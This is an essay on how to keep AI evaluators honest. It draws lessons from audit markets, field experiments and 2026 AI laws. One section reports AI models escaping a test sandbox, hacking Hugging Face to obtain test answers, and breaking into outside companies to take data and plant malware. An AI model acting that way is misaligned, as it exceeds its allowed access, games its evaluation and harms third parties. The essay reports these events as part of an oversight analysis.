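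### More inspections of factories

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a separate experiment on Gujarat's pollution rules. The researchers worked with the regulator to double how often its own inspectors visited some plants, and required it to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more often.

The researchers attribute the weak effect to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might make ten visits to those it expected to be dirtiest. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for these violators, so many of the extra visits probably had little chance of leading to such a penalty.

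A model fitted to the experiment's data estimates that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. Overseers of AI evaluators should therefore use any good evidence about where to look, such as a credible complaint. But the regulator had years of inspections to learn from, and the researchers still judged its information about pollution poor. An overseer of AI evaluators would start with almost no record of misconduct, and random re-checks are one way to build that record. They also prevent an evaluator from escaping scrutiny by learning which features attract it.

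### A fine that increased lateness

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known example of a penalty that backfired, an experiment at ten day-care centres in Israel. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who collected a child more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres abolished the fine.

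A teacher had to wait with the child and could see exactly who was late, so detection was not the problem. If parents had cared only about money and convenience, even a tiny fine should have reduced lateness slightly. A common explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy.

That guilt corresponds to D, the sense of duty in the extended honesty condition. If detection is certain and a fine adds $3 to L but reduces D by $10, the person is $7 closer to breaking the rule.

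An overseer could make the same mistake by charging evaluators a small fee for each incomplete log. An evaluator that had kept complete logs out of professional duty might start to treat gaps as an ordinary expense. It would be less likely to treat losing its licence that way. The experiment does not show how large a fine must be before deterrence outweighs the lost sense of duty, and its subjects were parents collecting their children, who differ in many ways from professionals signing a report.

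### What carries over to AI evaluation

The Gujarat experiment depended on cheap and reliable back-checks. The colleges repeated the auditors' tests with the same methods, usually within days of the audit, and compared the results with a fixed legal limit. An overseer may need the developer's permission and weeks of work to repeat an AI evaluation, and an honest re-run can still give a different score. Often there is no agreed limit to compare the score with.

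Paying evaluators for accuracy would therefore suit only some parts of an AI evaluation. An overseer could pay them for matching its own re-scoring of saved answers, because honest results then differ very little. Paying them for matching a full re-run would partly reward luck. Two evaluators using equally weak prompts could also agree closely and both miss a dangerous capability.

A cluster of readings just below the pollution limit exposed the Gujarat auditors. Such a cluster would also be hard to find in AI evaluation. It was visible in Gujarat because many plants were measured for the same pollutant against the same limit. AI evaluators use different tests on different models, so an overseer may have only a handful of comparable scores.

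Random assignment and central payment can be applied to AI evaluation more easily, because neither requires anyone to repeat a test. They would still be harder to organise than in Gujarat, which had dozens of certified audit firms with similar skills. An AI evaluator that specialises in biology cannot easily replace one that specialises in cyberattacks. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client. This would suit AI evaluators who need to learn a developer's systems, though it would also give them and the developer more time to collude.

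A permanent scheme would also need a tax or a levy on developers to fund it. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. The scheme would need legal force too, because a developer that can refuse an assigned evaluator could avoid the reform altogether. Gujarat could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet each year about 30% of the plants under the new system submitted none, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them.

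Honest evaluations would not necessarily make AI systems safer. In Gujarat, plants cut pollution where an accurate report was likely to lead to a severe penalty. If a developer can release a model regardless of what the evaluator finds, it has much less reason to act on the findings, other than to protect its reputation.

The experiment also lasted only two years. The researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually have colluded with auditors, and Olken raises a similar concern about villages that deal with the same auditors repeatedly.

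No one appears to have run a comparable field experiment on AI evaluators, but one might not need to be very large. If a reform cut false reports from 29% to 5%, as in Gujarat, a trial with about 40 independent evaluations in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the change. The organisers would still have to find out which reports were false, which in Gujarat required a surprise visit and standard instruments.

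## Evidence from established audit markets

Accounting firms, vehicle-testing garages and credit-rating agencies have been evaluating their own customers for decades. Their record covers larger sums and longer periods than the experiments do, but it is harder to interpret because inspections, rivals and fines were not randomly assigned to firms.

Much of the evidence comes from financial auditing in the United States. A publicly traded company must have its accounts audited, and it pays the accounting firm that audits them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects a selection of these audits. The company corresponds to the AI developer, the accounting firm to the evaluator, and the PCAOB to the overseer.

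### Auditors beyond the inspectors' reach

The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every firm that audits a company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Many of these firms are abroad, and some governments forbid the PCAOB to inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, used these bans to compare foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Both groups audited SEC-registered companies, but the second group knew that the PCAOB would not inspect its work.

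Lamoreaux's measures of audit quality included warnings that a company may not survive and reports that its internal controls are weak, both of which clients rarely welcome. He found that auditors open to inspection did better work, whether or not the country had its own audit regulator.

The honesty condition predicts this result, since the chance of selection is zero in one group and positive in the other. But a government that keeps inspectors out may also have weaker courts or laxer company law, and either could lower audit quality. More warnings also do not always mean better audits, because an auditor that fears inspectors may start to warn about healthy companies.

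Inspections can also improve audits by showing firms what they are doing wrong. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' work for clients that were based in 55 countries and not listed in the United States. The PCAOB has no direct interest in these clients, yet their audits improved after a firm's first inspection by more than the threat of inspection alone could explain, probably because the firm had changed its methods for all clients. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) similarly concludes that inspections prompted firms to correct faults in how they audited companies' internal controls. If AI evaluators respond the same way, re-checks would be useful even where careless work comes from inexperience and penalties would achieve little.

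*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* gives reasons why inspections might have failed. The PCAOB does not choose audits at random, so the faults it finds may not be typical of a firm's work. Correcting them tends to raise fees and produce more unfavourable opinions. The paper cites earlier research finding that both make clients more likely to dismiss their auditor, so a firm can lose business by improving its audits.

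### A leaked inspection list

Inspections deter cheating only if auditors cannot tell which audits the inspectors will choose. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained that information three years in a row, as the firm admitted in a settlement with the SEC (*In the Matter of KPMG LLP*, 2019).

The PCAOB's 2013 inspections found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits (46%), up from 34% a year earlier. A deficiency means the auditor's work fell short of the standards, though the accounts may still have been correct. KPMG made better results a priority and hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. He brought the confidential list of KPMG audits due for inspection in 2015. Sweet testified that a senior partner told him to "remember where [your] paycheck came from".

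The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked almost all the audit files. In March 2016, a PCAOB inspector who had just missed a promotion called a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. This time the files were still open, because professional standards gave KPMG 45 days after issuing its audit reports to assemble the supporting papers. KPMG staff reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list and suggested revisions for the audit teams to make.

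KPMG had often been criticised for how it audited banks' reserves against bad loans. In 2016 the inspectors had no comments on its audits of the general reserve, and they singled out two of the seven reviewed audits as unusually good. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks and found deficiencies in the auditing of loan reserves at six. At that rate, about four of the seven reviewed audits would have been deficient. This is only a rough measure of how much the warning helped, because the two sets of banks were small and may have differed in other ways.

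A leak of which evaluations will be re-checked can stop a high average detection probability from deterring cheating. If an overseer re-checks half of all evaluations and exposes 80% of the cheats it examines, p_d is 0.40 for an evaluator that doesn't know which half will be re-checked. An evaluator with the list can work honestly on that half and cheat on the rest, where p_d is zero. No fine would deter it, and in the running example it would gain an average of $150,000 per evaluation.

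KPMG now locks its files within two business days, which serves the same purpose as an AI evaluator's published Merkle root. Neither safeguard would have been enough in February 2017, when the inspector leaked to KPMG a list of 47 audits selected for inspection. KPMG was still carrying out those audits, so its staff could have done better work on them than on the rest. To prevent this, the inspector has to draw its sample after the work is finished, so that there is no list to leak beforehand.

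KPMG's management reported the scheme, which the PCAOB had not discovered itself. Sweet had warned a KPMG partner that her audit was on the list. The partner suspected that the information was confidential, and her concerns reached management. KPMG paid $50 million, which also covered widespread cheating on its internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

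AI evaluation is vulnerable to the same kind of leak because the field is so small that an overseer's staff will often have friends, former colleagues or future employers among the people they check.

### The gain from cheating at BF Borgers

BF Borgers was a small Colorado accounting firm with a large number of clients. The SEC (2024) charged the firm and its owner over audits and reviews that companies used in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. In more than 500 of those filings, an audit report falsely stated that the work met PCAOB standards.

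Staff at BF Borgers copied the working papers from a client's previous audit, changed the dates and presented them as new. The papers described planning meetings that never took place and recorded approvals by a partner and a second reviewer, neither of whom had looked at the work. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* adds that one employee entered the sign-offs for all three roles within seconds of each other, which anyone who checked the timestamps would have seen.

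BF Borgers agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million. Both accepted permanent bans from auditing work before the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings.

According to Hamilton & Associates Law Group, the PCAOB reported deficiencies in all seven of this firm's audits covered by its 2017 report, in eight of nine in 2019, and in every audit it examined in 2021 and 2022. The firm still grew from 80 clients in 2019 to 168 by the start of the 2021 inspection, when one partner was responsible for 147 audits. Inspection and detection were both likely, but years passed before the firm received a penalty large enough to stop it.

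Many other firms also had high deficiency rates, which may help explain the delay. Fortune (2024) gives rates of 80% and 66% in 2022 for two of the other ten busiest audit firms. A regulator that banned every firm with rates like these would ban many that had done real but imperfect work. To identify BF Borgers as a fraud, someone had to show that it had copied its audit workpapers.

Delayed penalties favour cheating because the gains accumulate in the meantime. An evaluator that gains $300,000 per job by cheating and completes four jobs before anyone acts has gained $1.2 million, so a penalty meant to cancel the gain from one job will be far too small.

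How much BF Borgers gained is unknown. Chris Vanover, a former PCAOB official, writes in Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* (2024) that the firm attracted small companies with low fees, and that it is unclear how the penalties compare with its profits. Fortune reports that more than 80% of its clients were too small for the large stock exchanges. Properly auditing most of them would therefore have cost much less than auditing a large company.

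The filings that lacked the required second review included 336 annual and 1,039 quarterly reports. The table gives a rough calculation that assumes the firm skipped the work behind all of them, using several invented figures for how much it saved. The last column gives the detection probability above which the $14 million in fines would have made the fraud unprofitable.

| Saved per annual report | Saved per quarterly report | Total saved | Detection probability needed |
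|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1,000 | $2.7 million | 19% |
| $10,000 | $2,000 | $5.4 million | 39% |
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $10.9 million | 78% |
| $30,000 | $6,000 | $16.3 million | More than 100% |

The firm lost more than the fines. The ban ended its business with public companies, and BusinessDen's *Shuttered ‘sham audit mill’ in Lakewood sued by clients in class action* (2024) reports that former clients sued it. If these losses came to another $10 million, the probability needed in the third row would fall from 78% to 45%. But the table also leaves out the profit from clients the firm could serve only because it skipped the work, which would raise the probability needed. The public record therefore does not show whether the penalty was too small or the owner thought he would never have to pay it.

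The ban also hurt the firm's clients, which had to find new auditors and, in many cases, have old accounts audited again. A regulator may hesitate to disrupt the clients of a very large firm in this way. KPMG had to pay a fine and take on an outside consultant, but it continued to audit. Overseers of AI evaluators could hesitate for a different reason. If only two or three organisations can test a model for biological risks, nobody could quickly replace one that was banned. Evaluators that know this will take the threat of a ban less seriously, so their expected loss from cheating will be smaller than the rules suggest.

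### Garages that compete for customers

BF Borgers kept growing even though its clients could have read some of its poor inspection results. A client that only needs a signed report may not mind how the auditor produced it. The effect of such clients is easiest to measure where thousands of evaluators run the same test.

In New York State, private garages test cars for excess emissions. The test price is fixed, so a garage cannot attract drivers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing cars that should fail. Satisfied drivers return for servicing and repairs, which are worth far more than the test. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

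Bennett and colleagues used a difference in the tests to check whether areas with many garages simply had cleaner cars. Cars built before 1996 took a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can defeat by making temporary adjustments or testing a different car. From 2004, newer cars took a test that reads the car's own computer. Competition increased leniency most for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which is hard to explain by differences in the cars alone.

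Leniency rose with each additional competitor up to the sixth. New garages, which had few regular customers and a high risk of failure, were the most likely to respond to competition with leniency. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less. All the garages faced the same law, but they differed in how much business they would lose by giving an honest result. That potential loss is part of G.

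These results count against Bova and colleagues' argument for a market with many auditors, which is that a company would have to collude with most of them. A company that chooses its own auditor needs to find only one who is lenient. If each evaluator has a 10% chance of being lenient, a developer has a 27% chance of finding at least one lenient evaluator among three, and an 88% chance among twenty. Assigning evaluators at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, removes the developer's advantage, so that having many evaluators is a protection again.

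AI developers are more exposed to public opinion than drivers are. Informed readers might discount a report from an evaluator known to be lenient, whereas people rarely ask which garage passed a car. But if a future law accepted a certificate from any licensed evaluator, developers would be in much the same position as drivers, and new evaluators looking for their first clients would be under the most pressure to be lenient.

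### Rating agencies with a reputation to lose

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued complex mortgage-based products chose and paid the agencies that rated those products. Many of the products received top grades and then collapsed. When accused of lax grading, the agencies replied that they would never have risked their reputation in this way.

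In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) used a formal model to examine whether concern for its reputation keeps a rating agency honest. They concluded that it does only if a large enough share of the agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it inflates ratings when its reputation is good.

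A simpler calculation with invented figures shows why the share matters. An agency can earn $100 million a year, part from ordinary bonds and part from complex products, whose issuers hire only lenient agencies. Each year of leniency carries a 10% chance of exposure, which would end all of the agency's business. The agency values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, so its future income from ordinary bonds is worth nine times what it earns from them in a year.

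If ordinary bonds bring in $80 million and complex products $20 million, a year of leniency gains the agency $20 million and costs it 0.1 × 9 × $80 million = $72 million on average, so it stays honest. If each brings in $50 million, leniency gains $50 million and costs $45 million on average, so the agency does better by inflating its ratings, even though the chance of exposure is the same.

Most AI evaluators have no equivalent of a rating agency's business rating ordinary bonds. Nearly all their work is testing new and complex systems for a handful of developers. An evaluator funded by philanthropy has a stronger incentive to be honest, provided that its donors would withdraw their money after a scandal. Evaluators also have less to lose by doing a new kind of test badly, because they have no record in it yet.

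Reputation can also reward the wrong behaviour. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, argues that caring about reputation differs from caring about reliable ratings. A rating agency whose analysis contradicts public opinion may protect its reputation by going along with it. An AI evaluator that finds a surprising danger in a model everyone else considers harmless would face a similar temptation.

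Mathis and colleagues recommend a "platform-pays" model, in which an issuer applies to a central platform, such as an exchange, and the platform chooses and pays the rating agency. This resembles the central pool in Gujarat, but nobody has tested it on ratings in a comparable experiment.

The collapse of highly rated products does not by itself prove that the agencies cheated, and here too the bad outcome is weak evidence of carelessness. The agencies may have honestly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once.

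### How well established audits work

Enforcement cases reveal only the misconduct that someone discovered. If regulators penalise ten firms a year, 20 firms could be cheating with a 50% chance of detection, or 200 with a 5% chance. Fewer cases could mean that deterrence is working or that inspectors have stopped looking.

The PCAOB's deficiency rates, by contrast, probably overstate how common deficient audits are. The PCAOB uses its own confidential analyses to choose which audits to inspect, and if these lead it to the riskiest audits, the average audit is better than the inspected ones. Therefore, neither the number of penalties nor the deficiency rate can be used to estimate the share of dishonest audits.

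Vehicle testing provides better evidence because researchers can examine every result, including those no inspector questioned. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in California, Mexico and New York estimating that garages fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. In a 2001 covert check in Salt Lake City, nearly 10% of garages openly tested one car in place of another.

Financial auditing seems to work better, at least where inspectors have access. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) examines whether investors trusted company accounts more after PCAOB inspections began. The inspections reached companies at different times, depending on their auditors and financial years, so the study could compare companies already affected with those not yet affected. Share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections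 began, which suggests that investors considered the figures more reliable.

Investors can misjudge audit quality, but they lose money when they do, and their judgement agrees with the studies that measured it more directly. Even in the year that alarmed KPMG, inspectors who were looking for faults found none worth reporting in 27 of 50 audits. The failures at BF Borgers were serious, but they mostly affected very small companies. This evidence suggests that paid auditors do useful work most of the time when a regulator can inspect their files, and that the worst misconduct is concentrated where clients want an auditor's signature at a low price.

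Unlike AI evaluators, financial auditors work to detailed public standards and can check a client's accounts against records held by banks, suppliers and customers. An AI evaluator often has only the developer's word for which model it tested.

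## AI evaluation in practice: incidents, contracts and laws

AI evaluators depend on developers to name the model, give access to it, often supply the computing, and sometimes provide the only records of what went wrong. The incidents below give some real costs and contract terms to compare with the invented ones in the running example, but they do not show that any evaluator cheated.

### Tests that reached real companies

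In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, during a test. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers.

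Anthropic reviewed its own records after this announcement and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had left a test environment online by mistake. The models took data from one company and put malicious software into the systems of another. Nobody detected the break-ins at the time.

An accident like the contractor's would count as careless testing only if the contractor had claimed to check that the environment was sealed and had not done so. Nothing in Freedman and Hadfield's account suggests that this happened. Punishing such accidents as misconduct would make false penalties more likely and drive honest evaluators away from running hacking tests.

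Making the evaluator pay for the damage gives it a financial reason to prevent break-ins. Suppose a $2,000 check of the network cuts the chance of a break-in from 1% to 0.1%, and a break-in causes $1 million of damage. The check prevents $9,000 of damage on average, so an evaluator will run it if it has to compensate the victims, but has no financial reason to if it pays nothing.

Anthropic could find the break-ins only because the records still existed and someone reviewed them. Harsh penalties could discourage evaluators from keeping or reviewing such records. If the penalty for a break-in were $1 million whether the evaluator reported it or someone else exposed it, and outsiders would expose only one in five, an evaluator that stayed silent would pay $200,000 on average, instead of $1 million for reporting it. An overseer that wants evaluators to search their old logs should therefore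 keep the penalty for self-reported break-ins below $200,000.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have discovered these incidents if the companies had kept quiet. They have an interest in the remedy they propose, since Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers. Their point about detection still seems right, although a verifier would have needed the network logs, not just the test reports, to discover the break-ins.

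### A $400,000 investigation

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of a developer's models), according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

Model use alone cost more than the $300,000 that an entire honest evaluation costs in the running example. At the same rate, an overseer would spend $40,000 to re-examine a tenth of the material, which is the assumed cost of a re-check in the inspection game. Repeating the whole analysis would cost $400,000.

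Free credits give an evaluator less reason to cut its work short, because it saves nothing by leaving free tokens unused. If tokens made up $80,000 of the $180,000 that the evaluator in the running example saves through careless work, free credits would reduce the saving to $100,000. But the evaluator also depends on the developer for future credits. If a favourable report raised its chance of receiving another $400,000 of credits by 20 percentage points, the expected gain of $80,000 would cancel that reduction.

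Nobody has measured how much a critical report reduces an evaluator's chance of being invited back. But METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

If the model used to analyse the attack is related to the models under investigation, it might overlook the same things they do. An overseer could test for this cheaply by giving a sample of the material to another company's model and comparing the findings.

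### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers could test several private versions of a model on the platform and withhold scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The platform's operators replied that the practice was not unfair because any developer could submit more models.

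Equal access to private testing doesn't remove the bias. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points above the average. The developer that can afford to test the most versions gets the biggest boost. Readers could allow for this if the leaderboard published the number of private versions beside each score, which would take almost no effort.

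The scores may all have been measured honestly, so rechecking the published one would reveal no error. An overseer needs to know how many versions were tested, just as it needs to know how many runs were made in a hacking test.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

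Depending on the task, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased versions of models. This is far more than the black-box access most evaluators get, and should make it harder for a developer to pass off a better-behaved model as the real one.

The limits on assessors' access apply more to people than to files. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors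 can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

These restrictions matter most for problems that nobody wrote down. An employee who knows that a team skipped a safety test may not tell an assessor if the company will learn of the conversation.

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had asked for stronger terms in a letter described by Jefferson Public Radio. They want developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, and to give several groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. Anthropic has proposed similar terms for a future law. *SB 813* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) quotes its plan, under which an evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it.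 The evaluator could criticise the developer's conduct freely if it kept trade secrets and security-sensitive details confidential.

Demand for evaluators may soon rise sharply. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, and OpenAI says its assessments also support its commitments under the accord. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, cites a White House statement that each of the six will hire an external auditor by the end of December. If every large developer needs an auditor at once and there are only a few auditors, an evaluator that loses one client can easily find another. This makes it safer for evaluators to publish unfavorable findings, but it also means that a careless evaluator has less to lose.

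### What the laws require of evaluators

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, from 2029 only auditors registered with the state's Government Operations Agency may audit the controls and systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 creates a second, voluntary tier of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the agency designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor or an IVO.

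Nine days later, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought the work forward. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq (2026), the agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs and its procedures for suspending them. The registry is also due to open in 2027, but the briefing gives two different deadlines for it, 1 May and 1 December.

In Illinois, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, goes further and makes audits compulsory. From 2028, developers of the most advanced models with annual revenues above $500 million must retain an independent auditor every year (National Law Review, 2026). The developers must also publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

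The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Fathom, which supports the bill, says the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field".

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to test general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to use independent external evaluators in most cases. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

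| Rule | Who chooses and pays the evaluator | Who can re-check | Records | What the evaluator can lose | How it can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | The audited company | The state agency, after a complaint; the accountancy board for accountants | Reports and supporting documents for 10 years | Registration; referral to the Attorney General | Written notice and a chance to correct or contest |
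| California SB 813 | The developer, at market rates that cannot depend on the result | The state agency | Adequate documentation; unredacted versions of its annual reports for 5 years | IVO status | Procedures due by May 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The state agency and Attorney General receive the report | Redacted report made public | Penalties fall on the developer | – |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Typically the developer | Federal overseers | – | Its licence | – |
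| EU AI Act | The developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | The Commission's AI Office can test the model itself | The developer keeps technical documentation | Fines fall on the developer | The developer can challenge a fine in court |

A dash marks a point that the summaries by National Law Review and Fathom do not cover.

### Gaps in California's rules

California's laws come closest to regulating the evaluator itself, so their wording matters most for the honesty condition. Under the registration law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency investigates when it receives a report of a violation, but the law does not provide for random re-checks. An auditor must give its audit report to the company it audited but need not publish it or send it to the state, so outsiders who could spot a fault may never see it.

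This leaves employees as the most likely source of complaints. The law forbids auditors from preventing staff from reporting suspected violations or punishing them for doing so. If three employees know that their firm skipped a transcript review, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. With six such employees, it is about 47%. Very small evaluators, which also have the least money to lose, could therefore be the hardest to catch.

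The record-keeping rule also has a gap. Auditors must keep for ten years the documents needed to show the basis of their results, but an auditor that discarded inconvenient runs could argue that those runs weren't part of that basis. The law doesn't require hashes, timestamps or a log of every run, though the agency could add these requirements by regulation.

An auditor facing removal from the registry may "cure or contest" the violation. Allowing a cure makes sense for honest mistakes, but an auditor that invented its results would lose very little if it could correct them after someone complained. The agency will have to decide which violations an auditor can cure.

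Legislators also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The signed version bars an individual from seeking or accepting such a job only while working on the audit. A company could therefore reward a favourable report with a well-paid job soon afterwards, and this reward would not appear in the audit contract.

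Other amendments probably reduced the temptation to cheat. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), early drafts of the second law would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the signed law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Suppose a developer faces a $100 million lawsuit that it has a 50% chance of losing. A certificate that lowered that chance to 30% would be worth $20 million to the developer, and one that lowered it to 45% would be worth $5 million. Developers will pay less for an undeserved certificate if it is worth less to them, but even $5 million is much more than a small evaluator could lose.

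In August, legislators removed the plan for a state commission and state-written minimum standards. BSA, a trade association of software companies, welcomed this but still thought a state framework for verifiers was premature. Without agreed standards, it will be harder for the agency to prove misconduct and for honest auditors to know what the agency expects.

### Penalties on developers

Illinois can fine a developer for violations such as failing to obtain an audit or making a false statement about catastrophic risk. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A first fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered. If the state had a 37.5% chance of exposing a false statement, as in the earlier bribery example, a $3 million fine would deter the statement only if the developer stood to gain less than about $1.1 million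 from it.

The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, enough to outweigh a large gain from cheating even if the probability of detection is low.

Penalties on developers can keep evaluators honest indirectly, by making developers less willing to pay for a false report. They do less to prevent careless testing that developers don't know about. Illinois also protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that repeated a careless evaluator's conclusions might have this defence, which would give it a reason not to ask how the evaluator worked.

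### California's November proposals

Newsom's executive order also set up a group of four experts, and the state published their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. The report recommends compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, against baseline standards set by the state, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). This would close one of the gaps in AB 1405, because the state would at least see which findings it might need to re-check.

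The state could also revoke the licences of verifiers that lack independence or expertise, and the report recommends that the state consider assigning evaluators itself. The report also proposes extending whistleblower protection at AI companies to contractors and former employees. A contractor who noticed that a test environment was connected to the internet might then be more willing to speak up.

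Another recommendation is to fund CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. Some of that money might do more good if it paid for re-checks. A 10% surcharge on each $500,000 evaluation would raise $50,000, enough to pay for a $40,000 re-check of that evaluation.

None of this is binding until the legislature acts. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

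### Licensed verifiers chosen by developers

The FRONTIER Act and SB 813 both let developers choose their own verifiers. The best argument for this is that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency does, and that competition will push them to improve their methods. Freedman and Hadfield expect a market for verification to draw engineers and auditors into a field whose experts now mostly work for the developers. Verifiers would also have a valuable license to lose.

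AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that verifiers have a financial reason to be lenient when developers choose and pay them. The essay says SB 813 failed, although Newsom signed the amended version. The essay's objection still applies, because the signed law bans payments that depend on the result but cannot stop a developer from hiring a different verifier the next year. New York's garages became more lenient under similar competition.

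Like other penalties based on later harm, revoking a verifier's licence when its work fails "in the field" punishes honest and careless verifiers almost equally if the harm is rare. Licensing would be a better deterrent if the government revoked a verifier's licence for claiming work it had not done.

According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them. If the state re-checked a random sample of the verifiers' work, it could measure how often verifiers chosen by their clients fall short.

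### Evaluators assigned by the state

Public assignment removes the reward for leniency, which in the running example lowers the gain from cheating from $300,000 to $180,000. If an evaluator has $800,000 to lose and re-checks expose 80% of cheats, the re-check rate needed to keep it honest falls from 47% to about 28%. The evidence for this remedy is stronger than for any of the others because of the Gujarat experiment, although that experiment tested it only as part of a package.

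A shared pool could fund evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should fund them jointly, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an organisation to accredit and fund evaluators.

The main objection is that public officials have interests too. A state might favour evaluators who are lenient with local employers, or exclude those whose politics it dislikes. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on how to do the most good, many of whose members worry about AI. Choosing by lottery among licensed evaluators would limit favouritism, but only where there are enough of them. If only two can test for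 biological risks, a lottery would still give the developer's preferred evaluator half the jobs.

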